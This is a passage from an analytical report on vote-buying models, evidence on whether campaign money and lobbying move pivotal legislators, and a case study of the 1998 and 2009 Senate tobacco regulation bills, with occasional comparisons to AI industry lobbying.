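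Suppose a bill needs the consent of a House gatekeeper, a majority of the House, 60 senators and the president, with no discharge petitions or veto overrides. Supporters who move first have to protect every stage, because opponents will attack the weakest one. They need *W* for the gatekeeper, about 2*W* for the House, 2.4*W* for the Senate and *W* for the president, or about 6.4*W* in total.

Opponents who move first need to hold only one stage. The cheapest options are the gatekeeper and the president, each of whom costs *W* to hold. Passing a bill therefore costs more than six times as much as blocking it when all stages are counted, compared with about 1.5 times as much when only the Senate is counted.

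These numbers depend on everyone starting out indifferent. A president or committee chair with strong views could cost far more than *W*, or nothing at all. But the calculation suggests that opponents should try to stop a bill before it reaches the floor, because at that stage they may need to win over only one person.

Legislators may benefit from being hard to win over. Myerson and Diermeier (1999), in *Bicameralism and Its Consequences for the Internal Organization of Legislatures*, use a vote-buying model to study how a second chamber and a presidential veto affect how a chamber organizes itself. In their model, as Le Breton and colleagues describe it, each chamber picks the hurdle factor that brings its own members the largest total payments. This could explain why a chamber would give a few members the power to block bills, though the party-based theory of gatekeeping explains the same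 power without outside money.

### When both sides can keep bidding

*Vote Buying* (Dekel, Jackson and Wolinsky, 2009) models two lobbyists who compete with up-front payments. The lobbyists take turns raising their offers for as long as they like, so neither has a guaranteed last move.

This makes a large difference in a committee of three indifferent members where a bill's supporters have $10 million and its opponents have $8 million. Each side pays only the members whose votes it wins, so if it is outbid for one member, it can spend that money on another.

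1. The opponents offer $4 million each to members 1 and 2.
2. The supporters offer slightly more than $4 million to member 1 and a token amount to member 3, which gives them a majority.
3. The opponents still hold member 2 for $4 million. They offer their other $4 million to member 3.
4. The supporters raise their offer to member 3 to slightly more than $4 million. They now hold two members for slightly more than $8 million.

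The opponents have only $4 million left to spend on members 1 and 3, which is not enough to win either. Splitting the money differently would not help, because the side with more money can always hold the two cheaper votes.

If both sides can foresee this, the opponents have no reason to make offers, and the supporters can win with token payments. An outsider would see almost no spending, even though the two sides had $18 million between them and the size of their budgets decided the result.

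Under Groseclose and Snyder's rules, the same supporters would lose, because they would need 1.5 times $8 million, or $12 million, to protect the committee from opponents who move last. The advantage of blocking therefore depends partly on the order of moves in the model, and it shrinks if supporters can answer every counteroffer.

Dekel and colleagues find that when legislators have views of their own and lobbyists have limited budgets, every legislator's views can matter, not just those of legislators near the middle. Each side's strength is its budget plus half the total value that legislators place on voting its way, so an extra dollar in the budget helps a lobbyist more than an extra dollar's worth of goodwill among legislators. If lobbyists can spend as much as they like, the result depends on how much each lobbyist values winning and on the preferences of a group of legislators near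 the median.

### Offers that depend on being decisive

*Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó 2007) shows that an outsider who can reward decisive votes differently from other votes can control a committee at no cost, even if every member dislikes the bill.

Suppose a bill's passage would hurt each of 100 senators by the equivalent of $1 million. A buyer promises $1.1 million to any senator who votes for cloture and is decisive, meaning exactly 60 senators voted yes. Other senators who vote yes get $1.

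A senator whose vote would be decisive gains by voting yes, because the $1.1 million payment is more than the $1 million loss. A senator whose vote would not be decisive cannot change the result, and gains $1 by voting yes. Voting yes is therefore the better choice whatever the others do, so all 100 senators do it. Because no single vote is then decisive, the buyer pays each senator only $1, or $100 in total, to pass a bill that costs the senators $100 million.

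The trick depends on two assumptions. First, the senators have to believe that the buyer would pay the $66 million owed if exactly 60 of them voted yes. Second, they have to care only about whether the bill passes. Real senators also have to defend their own votes at home, and a buyer would have to compensate them for that whether or not their votes were decisive. Dal Bó also studies legislators who care about their own votes, in analyzing how to protect committees from this kind of influence. The zero-cost result is best seen as a limiting case, but it explains why a legislator may sell a vote for little money after concluding that the bill will pass anyway.

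*Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* applies similar reasoning to offers that do not depend on who is decisive. In its example, a buyer who pays only two members of a three-member committee must spend 2 units to be sure of winning. Paying all three costs only slightly more than 8/9 of a unit, because each member is less likely to be decisive and so accepts less. The paper compares this with the union leader Jimmy Hoffa's attempt to bribe a jury, in which, according to testimony, he tried to convince jurors that he had already bought the others.

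### Threats that nobody has to carry out

In the models so far, legislators receive money in return for votes. An interest group can also threaten to fund a legislator's opponent. In *Political Threats and Patterns of Campaign Contributions* (Chamon and Kaplan, 2004), a group's offer to one candidate also depends on what the other candidate does.

Suppose two candidates each have a 50% chance of winning. An industry wants a policy that voters dislike, and supporting the policy lowers a candidate's chances by two percentage points. The industry has enough money to raise a candidate's chances by ten points. It tells both candidates that if only one of them supports the policy, that candidate will get all the money.

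If candidate A refuses to support the policy, candidate B can support it and have a 58% chance of winning, or also refuse and stay at 50%. If A supports it, B can support it too and stay at 50%, or refuse and fall to 42%. B does better by supporting the policy in both cases, and A faces the same choice. So both support it, and the industry gets its policy whoever wins, without spending anything.

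The threat works only when the race is fairly close. If one candidate is almost certain to win, funding the other changes little, so the industry has to offer the likely winner a contribution instead. The model therefore predicts that groups with no party loyalty will give mostly to candidates in safe seats, while groups that strongly prefer one party will spend mainly in close races, where their money can change who wins. Chamon and Kaplan found both patterns in contributions to House candidates.

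They offer the model as an answer to an old puzzle about why there is so little money in politics, given what it is supposed to buy. The federal sugar program was worth more than $1 billion to US sugar producers in 1998, according to a government estimate they cite, while the industry's campaign contributions in that election cycle came to $2.8 million. Other researchers take such figures as a sign that contributions have little influence. In the threat model, contributions are small because the industry rarely has to make them. Tighter limits could even increase the amount groups actually contribute, since a group that could no longer make a serious threat might have to start paying.

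Small contributions fit both explanations, so they cannot show which is right. The model also assumes that candidates believe the threat, but the group might prefer to save its money after a candidate refuses. A group that is active in many races has a better reason to follow through, because spending heavily to defeat one candidate can frighten others.

The model dates from 2004, before super PACs existed, and their unlimited spending makes this kind of threat much larger. A group can also use the same reserve to threaten many members at once. With $100 million, it could threaten to spend $10 million against each of 50 members, and it would have enough money to follow through as long as no more than ten defied it.

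### A laboratory test

Fehrler and Schneider tested Groseclose and Snyder's model with students in Zurich, who earned real money. In each pair, the students played opposing lobbies. A computer played the legislators and always took the better deal. In the main version, 82 students competed for the votes of a seven-member committee, with the supporters of a change moving first. Winning was worth 300 points to the supporters and 12, 60 or 180 points to the opponents, depending on the round.

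The model predicts that the supporters will win unless the opponents are willing to pay up to 180 points. In the table, the observed size of the winning side is an average over the rounds the supporters won.

| Opponents' prize | Legislators' starting views | Votes on winning side: predicted | Observed | Supporters' total offers: predicted | Observed | Supporters won |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
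| 12 | Almost indifferent | 7 | 5.8 | 25 | 69 | 80% |
| 12 | All against | 4 | 5.1 | 128 | 149 | 73% |
| 60 | Almost indifferent | 7 | 6.6 | 109 | 126 | 66% |
| 60 | All against | 6 | 6.2 | 238 | 141 | 49% |
| 180 | All against | Supporters lose | None | 0 | 18 | 0% |
| 12 | Three for, four against | 4 | 4.8 | 32 | 70 | 76% |
| 60 | Three for, four against | 6 | 6.1 | 142 | 138 | 49% |

Students did buy more votes than they needed, and the winning sides were usually larger in the rounds where the model predicted they would be. The model's exact predictions were much less accurate. Supporters often spent too much when winning was cheap. When it was expensive, about a third of them offered nothing, although winning would still have been profitable.

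The students also had trouble with the reasoning behind equal protection. When all seven legislators had the same starting views, at least 85% of the supporters' offers made each paid member equally expensive to win back. When views differed, only about a third did. Many students probably offered everyone the same amount because it was easy.

Some opponents paid more to win than their prize was worth. This contradicts the assumption that a side will stay out if it cannot profit, and a company in a bitter political fight could plausibly overpay too.

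In another version, the two sides made their offers at the same time. The model's predictions about the number of offers explained only 10% of the variation, down from 42% when the sides took turns and the legislators were similar. Both sides made offers, as the theory predicts for simultaneous moves. But the supporters won more often than before, although the theory predicted they would win less often.

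The experiment supports the general claim that buyers will pay for extra votes as protection. It cannot show whether members of Congress respond to money, because the researchers programmed the experiment's legislators to respond to it.

### Predictions for the cases

Together, the pivot model and the vote-buying models make several predictions that real fights over legislation can test.

1. Opponents will concentrate on the stage where blocking is cheapest, which is often a committee chair or party leader. Contested bills should therefore die without a floor vote more often than they lose one. If a bill does reach the Senate floor, the senators near the 60th vote should decide it.
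2. When only one side is spending, most of the money should go to members who are close to indifferent. When two sides compete, the winner should also pay friends whom the other side could afford to turn. Members with views too strong for either side to change should get little.
3. A single buyer with no rival should stop at the votes it needs, so its bill should pass narrowly. A much larger majority could mean that supporters were protecting themselves against a rich opponent. It could also mean that most members simply disliked the status quo, so the vote count alone cannot separate the two explanations.
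4. Low spending does not show that money had no influence, since the losing side may see no point in bidding and a credible threat may never need to be carried out. Heavy spending by both sides suggests that neither could predict the result.
5. A group that cares about one policy and not about which party wins should rarely have to spend in close races. If it spends heavily against a candidate there, its threat has probably failed in that race, and the spending may be meant as a warning to others.

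## Evidence on whether political money follows and moves pivotal members

The vote-buying models predict that money will go to the members who can pass or block a bill, and that it will change what some of them do. There is fairly good evidence that money goes to these members, but weaker evidence that it changes what they do, mostly because researchers can rarely tell whether a donation changed a member's behavior or went to someone who already agreed with the donor.

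### Where the money goes

In *Pivotal Power Brokers*, Mixon, Crocker and Black (2005) tested whether the senators who matter most under the filibuster raise more money. They estimated that certain pivotal moderates raised about $2.12 million more per two-year cycle, adjusted for inflation, than other senators. More than 200 PACs would have to give the legal maximum to supply that much. Pivotal status was even more strongly linked to PAC money than to total contributions, as would be expected if PACs care more about policy than individual donors do. But moderate senators often come from closely divided states, where campaigns cost more, so the reliability of the estimate depends on how well the study separated the effect of being pivotal from the effect of facing a hard race.

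In the House, too, moderates receive more contributions than members at the ideological extremes, according to Buzard and Saiegh's *Lobbying and Legislative Uncertainty* (2016). In their model, lobbyists don't know exactly how each member will vote. They get the most for their money from a member who could go either way, because a payment does the most to raise the odds of that member voting as they want.

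Corporate money also follows formal power. Ansolabehere, Snyder and Tripathi (2000), in *Are PAC Contributions and Lobbying Linked?*, compared two kinds of groups that gave to House candidates between 1988 and 1998. "High-demand" groups, nearly all corporations and trade associations, spent at least $6 on lobbying for every $1 their PACs gave. "Low-demand" groups, which included many unions and single-issue groups, spent 90 cents or less.

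Becoming a committee chair raised a typical member's receipts from high-demand groups by about 35%, compared with 15% from low-demand groups. Low-demand groups responded more to close races. When a member's opponent spent one standard deviation more than usual, low-demand groups gave about $36,000 extra and high-demand groups about $20,000.

Even the groups that seemed most interested in access gave more when a race was close. One explanation is that incumbents at risk of losing need money and will do more for donors. This makes it harder to apply Chamon and Kaplan's prediction that groups without party loyalty will give mostly to safe seats. A corporation that gives in a close race could be trying to change who wins, or just buying access at a good time.

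Chairs may have been good fundraisers before they got the job, so it helps to follow the same people as their positions change. Fouirnaies and Hall (2016) did this in *How Do Interest Groups Seek Access to Committees?*, using data from all 99 state legislative chambers between 1988 and 2014. Interest groups gave legislators more once they joined a committee that handled the groups' business. Joining the Rules Committee, which sets the terms on which bills reach the floor, brought in more money than joining the main tax or spending committee.

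Some chambers also moved the power to appoint committee members from one leader to another. Gaining this power attracted more money than joining a relevant policy committee did on average. After states adopted term limits, groups stopped giving extra money to leaders who had it, perhaps because there was less time to build relationships with them.

These results fit the theory that gatekeepers are valuable, although state legislatures may differ from Congress. They don't show whether donors wanted the gatekeepers to block bills or advance them.

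Donors also pay attention to timing. Since 2008, registered lobbyists have had to disclose their personal campaign contributions. During the debate over the Affordable Care Act, from November 2008 to March 2010, health care lobbyists made up about a third of those filing reports but gave 62% of the lobbyist money that went to senators. Their weekly gifts to members of the two Senate committees writing the bill rose from about $21,000 to $39,000, while those to other senators fell from $44,500 to $37,000.

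Part of that increase probably had nothing to do with health care, because other lobbyists also increased their gifts to members of the same two committees, by 46%. A lobbyist with a client in a senator's home state was far more likely to give to that senator, whatever committees the senator sat on.

*Systemic and Sequential Links between Campaign Donations and Lobbying*, which uses more than 75 million lobbying and donation records, found that interest groups donate to legislators they expect to handle the issues the groups will lobby on later.

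### Few groups both lobby and give

Most organizations that lobby the federal government don't make PAC contributions. In *Conflating Lobbying and PACs*, Furnas, LaPira and Brock (2025) found that between 1998 and 2018, about 34,000 organizations lobbied without contributing, about 9,500 contributed without lobbying, and only 3,427 did both. Most groups that lobby must therefore have some way of getting meetings that doesn't depend on a PAC, though some of their lobbyists may donate their own money.

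The small group of organizations that both lobbied and made political contributions nonetheless accounted for about 75% of all lobbying spending. Ansolabehere, Snyder and Tripathi had found a similar pattern in data from the late 1990s. A fifth of the groups in their sample both lobbied and contributed, and that fifth accounted for 70% of combined spending on the two activities and 86% of PAC contributions.

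Interest groups spent $2.8 billion on lobbying and PAC gifts in 1997 and 1998, almost 92% of it on lobbying. ProMarket's *The Myth That Lobbying and Campaign Giving Are the Same* (2026) describes groups that do both as adding PAC spending to an already large lobbying operation, rather than substituting it for lobbying.

According to Furnas and colleagues, groups that also lobby supplied more than 65% of PAC contributions in 1998 but only about 30% in 2018. A larger share of election money now comes from organizations that don't lobby, so it is harder to connect to a particular request.

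A large AI company is much more like the few well-funded organizations that do both than like the typical lobbying group. So although the low overlap is a good reason not to treat all political money as one thing, it is weak evidence about how such a company would behave.

### Why a match between gifts and votes proves little

Kalla and Broockman explain in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* that comparing contributions with votes can suggest influence where there is none or hide real influence.

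Suppose 50 senators will vote with an industry and 50 will vote against it, whatever happens. The industry gives money only to its 50 supporters, to help them win re-election. Contributions would then correlate perfectly with votes, even though the money didn't change how anyone voted.

Suppose an industry wants to pass a bill that needs 60 votes in the Senate. Fifty senators firmly support it, 30 firmly oppose it, and 20 are undecided. Without any money, six of the undecided senators would vote yes and the bill would fail with 56 votes. The industry gives money only to the 20 undecided senators, ten of them vote yes, and the bill passes with exactly 60. Half of the senators who received money voted yes, compared with 62.5% of those who did not. A simple comparison would therefore suggest that the money lost votes, when it actually added the four votes the bill needed to pass.

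The better a donor is at finding pivotal members, the more misleading this comparison becomes.

Controlling for party and ideology helps, but donors may know things about a member that those measures miss. Lalisse (2022), in *Measuring the Impact of Campaign Finance on Congressional Voting*, used donation records and the text of bills to predict votes in Congress with more than 90% accuracy. Data on a member's donors helped predict votes even after accounting for party. This could be because the donors influenced the member or because they were good at picking members who agreed with them.

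It can also be hard to tell from a donation's timing whether it influenced a vote. A donor who pays after a vote may have promised the money beforehand, or may be rewarding a vote that the member would have cast anyway.

### The skeptical case and the replies to it

*Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) makes the best-known case that contributions have little effect on votes. It reviews nearly 40 studies of PAC money and voting in Congress. In about three out of four tests, contributions had no statistically significant effect or appeared to reduce support for the donor's position.

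They then ran their own test, using the US Chamber of Commerce's ratings of House members from 1978 to 1994. The ratings run from 0 to 100 and measure how often a member voted with the business lobby. With basic controls for party and district, an extra $60,000 from corporate PACs raised a member's rating by at most two points, and an extra $50,000 from labor PACs lowered it by about six. Replacing a Democrat with a Republican raised the rating by more than 30 points.

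The most convincing version of the test compared each member's interest group ratings over time. If money changes votes, a member's rating should rise after corporate contributions increase. The effect of contributions almost disappeared in this comparison, and ratings from five other interest groups gave similar results.

Contributions also seem too small to be buying votes. Defense contractors and their employees gave $13.2 million in the 2000 elections, when the government was spending about $134 billion a year on defense contracts. Four in ten Fortune 500 companies had no PAC, and only 4% of PAC gifts to congressional candidates were at or near the legal limit. If contributions reliably bought policy, companies would surely have given more. The paper argues that most campaign money came from individuals who gave small amounts because they cared about politics, much as people give to charity.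 Members could raise enough from these donors that no single interest group had much leverage.

Contributions on the two sides of an issue tend to cancel out, according to a 2009 book by Frank Baumgartner and four other political scientists, who studied 98 policy issues. This is another reason to doubt that money decides outcomes, but it is a weaker one when nearly all the money is on one side.

The statistical evidence makes it unlikely that ordinary PAC gifts change most members' votes on most bills, but an industry that wants to block one bill may need to change only a few. Suppose contributions persuaded four House members to switch sides on a close vote, and each switch moved the member's rating by five points. The average rating across all 435 members would change by less than 0.05 points, which a test based on these ratings would almost certainly miss.

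Some studies of single industries have found large effects. In 1985, for example, the House approved sugar subsidies by 267 to 146, and Thomas Stratmann estimated that it would have narrowly rejected them without the industry's contributions.

The 2003 review also predates super PACs. According to Kalla and Broockman, PACs put only about $20 million into independent spending in the 2000 elections, while independent groups spent more than $1 billion in 2012. They also warn against looking only at the money donors spend, which they compare to studying the role of guns in robberies by counting only the guns fired. A threat that works, as in Chamon and Kaplan's model, leaves no contribution in the data.

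### Close votes in the House

If unopposed vote buyers often buy only the votes they need, many more bills should pass by a vote or two than fail by that margin. *Vote Buying in the US Congress* (Matter, Roberti and Slotwinski, 2019) tested this on 12,404 House votes from 1990 to 2014.

Results just above 50% were about 1.85 times as common as results just below it. In election years, when members presumably need money most, they were about three times as common. In other years the ratio was only 1.24, which could easily be chance.

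Vote buying isn't the only possible cause, because leaders also postpone bills they expect to lose and members trade votes with each other. So the researchers also looked at donations from four weeks before each vote to four weeks after it. House members together received about $190,000 more per day around votes that barely passed than around votes that barely failed. The gap was already there in the days before the vote, so it wasn't only a reward for the result. It came mostly from donations to members who voted yes, and small donations from individuals did not follow the same pattern.

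An unusual number of votes also passed by slightly more than the minimum. Matter and colleagues suggest that buyers may have secured a few spare votes in case someone backed out at the last minute.

This is probably the best evidence that money affects contested votes across many subjects, but it is indirect. Leaders and lobbyists can often estimate the count beforehand, so some donors may have given early to the side they expected to win. Leaders may also fight hardest for narrow wins on the bills that industries care about most, in which case the bill's importance would explain both the close result and the extra donations.

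The donation test also has less data than it seems to. Its roughly 707,000 observations include each vote 57 times, once for each day in the window, and votes in the same week share most of those days.

### What donors get: access

Donors often give to legislators who already favor them, so Kalla and Broockman ran an experiment to avoid this problem. In the summer of 2013, the liberal group CREDO Action asked 191 House offices for meetings about a bill to ban a chemical. The CREDO members it wanted to bring had all donated to political campaigns. The researchers randomly chose about a third of the offices to get an email calling these people "local campaign donors". The email to the other offices called them "local constituents".

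| Who agreed to meet the group | Offices told they were donors | Offices told they were constituents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The member of Congress or chief of staff | 12.5% | 2.4% |
| Any senior official, including the two above | 18.8% | 5.5% |
| Anyone at all | 51.6% | 56.7% |

Donors were more likely to meet with someone important, though they were no more likely to get a meeting at all. The difference for senior officials is very unlikely to be due to chance, although 12.5% is only eight offices. The email didn't say that anyone had given to that particular member, so some offices may have been responding to the hope of future donations. A large donor who knows the member personally would probably get more access than an anonymous group did from a few words in an email.

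The experiment provides almost no evidence about votes. Only nine House members agreed to cosponsor the bill during the study, the rate was the same in both groups, and the House never voted on it. An earlier experiment, which Ansolabehere, Snyder and Tripathi describe, found that congressional staff were equally willing to schedule a meeting with a lobbyist called a "PAC director" and one called an "executive". But that experiment didn't mention contributions, so it was a weaker test of whether money buys access.

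### Effort rather than votes

A meeting with a senior official may lead a member to work harder on an issue without changing their vote. Hall and Wayman (1990), in *Buying Time*, argue that researchers found little influence from money because they looked at floor votes. Hall and Wayman expected money to matter more in committee, where it could affect how much members took part, and they found solid support for this in data from three House committees.

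Money could plausibly affect members' work in committee. A floor vote is public and easy for an opponent to use in a campaign ad, but few voters will notice whether a member spent a week negotiating an amendment or skipped the markup.

Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, apply similar reasoning to lobbying, modeling it as a "matching grant" of policy information, political intelligence and labor to carefully chosen legislators. In their model, the lobbyist aims to help allies do more of what they already want to do, rather than to change anyone's mind.

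Suppose a member's staff has 100 hours this month. The member would like to weaken an AI bill in committee but cares more about housing. Writing a good amendment to the AI bill would take 60 hours, so the staff doesn't write one. Then a company's lobbyists draft the text, gather evidence and find out which colleagues might support it, which reduces the staff's work to 20 hours. The member now offers the amendment, and the staff still has 80 hours for housing. The same help would be useless to a member who wanted the bill to stay strong.

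This explains why lobbyists spend so much time with people who already agree with them, which would make little sense if their job were to win over opponents. The theory doesn't rule out vote buying, since lobbyists also approach undecided members. Support for an ally doesn't show which theory is right, because the vote buyers in Groseclose and Snyder's model also pay allies to keep them loyal. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to know whether the ally did more work or only stayed loyal.

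Subsidies can also influence policy without making members less responsive to their voters. Serlin and You (2025) point out in *Lobbying and Legislative Representation* that lobbying can make a legislator less responsive only if the groups lobbying that legislator want something different from what constituents want. If a company helps only members whose voters already want light AI rules, those members can represent their districts faithfully and still get far more staff time for their amendments than members whose voters want strict rules.

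## Tobacco: the bill that failed in 1998 and the law that passed in 2009

The Senate has twice decided whether to let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulate cigarettes. In June 1998, a bill to do so fell three votes short of cloture. In June 2009, a narrower bill passed by 79 to 17. The tobacco companies fought the first bill together but disagreed about the second, so comparing the two gives a rough idea of how much a united industry matters.

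### The deal behind the 1998 bill

In June 1997 the tobacco companies reached a settlement with the attorneys general of most states, who wanted to recover the cost of treating sick smokers. The companies would pay $368.5 billion and restrict their advertising in return for limits on lawsuits. Both sides needed Congress to put the deal into law. In the final Senate debate, Slade Gorton of Washington argued that the advertising limits would be unconstitutional without the companies' consent (Congressional Record, 1998).

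John McCain, the Arizona Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, sponsored the bill, S. 1415. According to Voteview's *Key Vote 105th Congress > Senate > Vote 459*, it would have given the FDA power over tobacco products and penalized companies if teenage smoking did not fall by set amounts. It also would have capped the companies' payments on legal claims at $6.5 billion a year and raised the price of cigarettes by $1.10 a pack. The committee approved the bill 19 to 1.

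The companies then withdrew their support. In April the five largest put together a $40 million campaign of television, radio and newspaper ads against the bill, according to *US Senate kills tobacco bill* (Grey, 1998). By mid-June McCain put the spending at $50 million or more. Both figures come from critics of the industry, but they are similar.

The ads presented the bill as a tax increase, and so did its opponents in the Senate. Lauch Faircloth of North Carolina called it a $577 billion tax on working people and said those earning less than $40,000 a year would pay 61% of it. In Snyder's one-buyer model, a lobbyist whose position is far from the median prefers an obscure issue. The tobacco companies could not keep this issue obscure, so they tried to persuade voters that it was about taxes.

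### Four weeks of amendments

The bill spent almost four weeks on the Senate floor and changed a great deal. Voteview's *105th Congress > Senate > Vote 443* records that on May 21 the Senate voted 61 to 37 against setting aside an amendment on the companies' legal liability. By mid-June the bill had no limit on liability. Charles Robb, a Virginia Democrat, said the companies needed such a limit as a reason to accept restrictions on their advertising. Without it, they would bear the costs of a settlement and get little of the protection they had bargained for.

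Senators rejected some changes. A proposal to raise the tax to $1.50 a pack lost 58 to 40, with 13 Democrats voting against it, according to California Healthline's *TOBACCO*.

Republicans proposed most of the expensive additions, including money to fight illegal drugs and relief from the "marriage penalty", the extra income tax some couples pay because they are married. The Senate also capped the fees of lawyers who sued the companies. McCain said the bill now contained $190 billion in tax cuts, nearly 40% of its total. Dianne Feinstein, a California Democrat, said the tax and drug amendments had used up almost all the money for public health.

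Majority Leader Trent Lott had asked for much of this. Tom Harkin of Iowa quoted Lott as saying on June 5 that there would be no bill without the marriage penalty and drug provisions. Two days later, by Harkin's account, Lott complained that greed had set in and the bill had lost its focus.

Democrats thought Republicans were adding provisions to the bill to defeat it. That may be true of some, but others could have wanted a tax cut and still disliked the rest of the bill. Either way, the additions gave opponents more spending to object to.

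Democrats kept filing cloture motions in the meantime. California Healthline reported that they hoped to push moderate Republicans into demanding action from Lott. The third attempt, on June 11, got only 43 votes, according to the U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress*.

### Three votes short

On June 17 Lott filed a fourth cloture motion and announced that he would vote against it. It failed, with 57 votes for and 42 against. Forty-three of the 45 Democrats voted for it, as did 14 Republicans, including moderates such as John Chafee, Susan Collins and Olympia Snowe. Arlen Specter, a Pennsylvania Republican, was ill and did not vote.

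Ted Stevens of Alaska then objected that the bill broke the spending limits in the Budget Act. Supporters needed 60 votes to waive the objection and got 53, with 46 against. The Senate had agreed beforehand to vote on the waiver itself, though California Healthline described this as a vote to set the waiver motion aside. That description seems unlikely, because it would mean that 53 senators opposed the bill minutes after 57 had voted to advance it. The bill went back to committee, and Congress never passed it.

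The two Democrats who voted against cloture were Robb and Wendell Ford of Kentucky. Their votes and Specter's would have brought the total to exactly 60. Specter had taken the anti-smoking side in earlier votes on the bill, so there is a good case that Ford and Robb were pivotal.

Neither Ford's vote nor Robb's looks like a simple case of vote buying, because both had strong reasons at home to vote no, whatever the industry offered. Ford was retiring, so he had no use for campaign contributions. He had supported the $1.10 increase, and the bill contained his plan to help tobacco farmers while keeping the federal program that limited production and supported prices. But two Republicans, Richard Lugar and Mitch McConnell, were promoting a rival plan to end that program within three years. Ford said this would cut the value of Kentucky farmland by $7 billion. Robb said the bill put too heavy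 a burden on too many Virginians and did little for public health.

Some of the 40 Republicans who voted no said they wanted a different bill. Kay Bailey Hutchison of Texas pointed out that cloture would rule out an alternative from Orrin Hatch of Utah, which was closer to the 1997 settlement. Stevens had voted for McCain's bill in committee, expecting the Senate to improve it. Stevens also chaired the Appropriations Committee, which had 13 spending bills waiting, and said the tobacco bill had taken up too much time.

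The cloture count probably makes the bill look closer to passing than it was. Senators who expected the motion to fail could vote for it without helping the bill become law. At least four of the 57 who voted for cloture then voted against waiving the budget objection, and the waiver fell seven votes short. Winning over Ford and Robb would therefore not have been enough to save the bill.

### The money and the votes

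The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Strong Link Shown Between Senate Votes Against Tobacco Bill And Tobacco Political* (1998) compared senators' votes on the McCain bill with the tobacco money they had received since 1987. The group, which supported the bill, scored each senator on eight votes and counted the cloture vote twice.

| Senators' score on the bill | Number of senators | Average tobacco money, January 1987 to March 1998 | Average in latest election cycle |
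| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 67 or higher (mostly for the bill) | 50 | $8,108 | $3,960 |
| 33 or lower (mostly against) | 43 | $34,083 | $17,509 |

Senators who opposed the bill had received about four times as much tobacco money as those who supported it, though the companies may have given to senators who already agreed with them. Stevens, who was among the lowest scorers, said he took no tobacco contributions.

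The contributions were also small. The 43 low scorers received a total of about $1.5 million in just over 11 years. The companies spent more than 25 times that on ads in the spring of 1998. If the companies' money defeated the bill, the ads are a more likely explanation than the contributions.

Some money reached senators through their parties. McConnell ran fundraising for Senate Republicans, and Ford asked whether "big bucks" for their campaign committee explained the effort to kill the bill, but he offered no proof. The National Center for Tobacco-Free Kids (1998) alleged in a complaint to the Federal Election Commission that five tobacco companies had apparently broken election law in a way that directly affected the cloture vote.

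Two 2004 studies of tobacco votes more generally reached different conclusions. *Where there's smoke there's money* (Luke and Krauss, 2004) compared tobacco PAC contributions with the votes of 527 members of Congress on 49 tobacco-related bills between 1997 and 2000. Republicans took the industry's side more than three times as often as Democrats. For each additional $10,000, a Republican was only 3.5% more likely to vote with the industry, while the link was stronger for Democrats. Luke and Krauss concluded that contributions, party and conditions in members' states all influenced votes.

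At the Republican rate, the gap of about $26,000 between the two groups of senators in the table would correspond to a difference of about 9% in the likelihood of a pro-tobacco vote, which is small compared with the difference between the parties. The stronger link among Democrats fits the vote-buying models, because a Democrat who sides with tobacco has to break with the party and may need more persuading. But the link would also be stronger if companies gave mostly to the few Democrats who already agreed with them.

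In *Campaign Contributions and Congressional Voting on Tobacco Policy, 1980–2000*, Wright (2004) found that members' views on business and regulation explained the industry's success better than PAC money did. Wright also argued that members from tobacco-growing areas were usually too few to protect even the price-support program, let alone decide votes on cigarette taxes.

The 1998 cloture vote fits Wright's argument quite well. Six southern states (Georgia, Kentucky, North Carolina, South Carolina, Tennessee and Virginia) grew most of the country's tobacco, and nine of their 12 senators voted against cloture. The other 33 no votes all came from Republicans from other states. OnTheIssues' *Senate Votes on 1998-161* lists conservatives from states such as Idaho and Wyoming among them.

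Both studies found that something other than money mattered a great deal, but they differ on how much additional influence contributions had. Pro-business Republicans may attract more tobacco money than moderate ones. If so, comparing members within the party would attribute some of the effect of ideology to contributions. This makes Wright's explanation more convincing for most votes, but money may still have moved a few senators near the 60-vote line.

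### How the industry split

The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009 gave the FDA authority over the content, marketing and advertising of cigarettes. It left out the 1998 bill's tax increase, legal settlement and payments to farmers. The states had settled their lawsuits directly with the companies in November 1998, so Congress no longer had to decide who would pay whom.

Philip Morris, the largest cigarette company, supported the new bill, while its main rivals, Reynolds American and Lorillard, opposed it. A rule that applies to a whole industry can favor one company over another. Limits on advertising make it harder for smaller brands to win customers from a market leader such as Philip Morris's Marlboro, and requiring FDA approval for new products has a similar effect. According to The Washington Times (2009), North Carolina's two senators, Richard Burr and Kay Hagan,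 argued that FDA control over ingredients would hold back safer tobacco products.

Groseclose and Snyder's model shows why a split among the companies could matter so much. Suppose they would together pay $100 million to stop a bill, half of it from the largest company. If all 100 senators are indifferent and supporters must move first, passing the bill costs supporters about $244 million. That falls to $122 million if the largest company stays out, and if it spends its $50 million in support of the bill, the other supporters need only $72 million. The same arithmetic would apply if AI companies divided over a federal bill.

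But the industry's split helped supporters of regulation only once Philip Morris and the health groups could back the same bill. Philip Morris had supported FDA bills as early as the 2001–2002 Congress, but health groups opposed them as too weak, and none became law. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Tobacco Industry Gave More Than $9.4…* criticized one such bill, with 17 House sponsors, as ineffective.

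The votes of tobacco-state senators changed in a way that fits the industry's split. Both Virginia senators voted against cloture in 1998. By 2009 Philip Morris had its headquarters in Richmond, and neither Virginia senator voted against the bill's passage. Reynolds and Lorillard were based in North Carolina, whose senators led the opposition. One of them, Hagan, was the only Democrat to vote against passage, according to CSP Daily News. The comparison is imperfect because Virginia had replaced a Republican senator with a Democrat in the meantime. North Carolina's senators also had 12,000 tobacco farms and 65,000 industry jobs to consider, regardless of what the companies wanted.

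### The margin in 2009

The final vote makes the bill look safer than it was a few days earlier. Cloture still required 60 votes, even with one seat vacant.

| Date in 2009 | Question | Yes | No |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2 | Cloture on taking up the bill | 84 | 11 |
| June 8 | Cloture on the Senate's substitute text | 61 | 30 |
| June 10 | Cloture on the bill | 67 | 30 |
| June 11 | Passage | 79 | 17 |

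On June 8 supporters had one vote to spare. Seven Republicans joined 52 Democrats and the two independents, according to *Senate vote a sea change for tobacco* (2009). To win over hesitant Republicans, Majority Leader Harry Reid promised to try to give tobacco-state senators a chance to propose their alternative. Such a promise counts as an offer in a vote-buying model, even though it requires only some floor time and no money.

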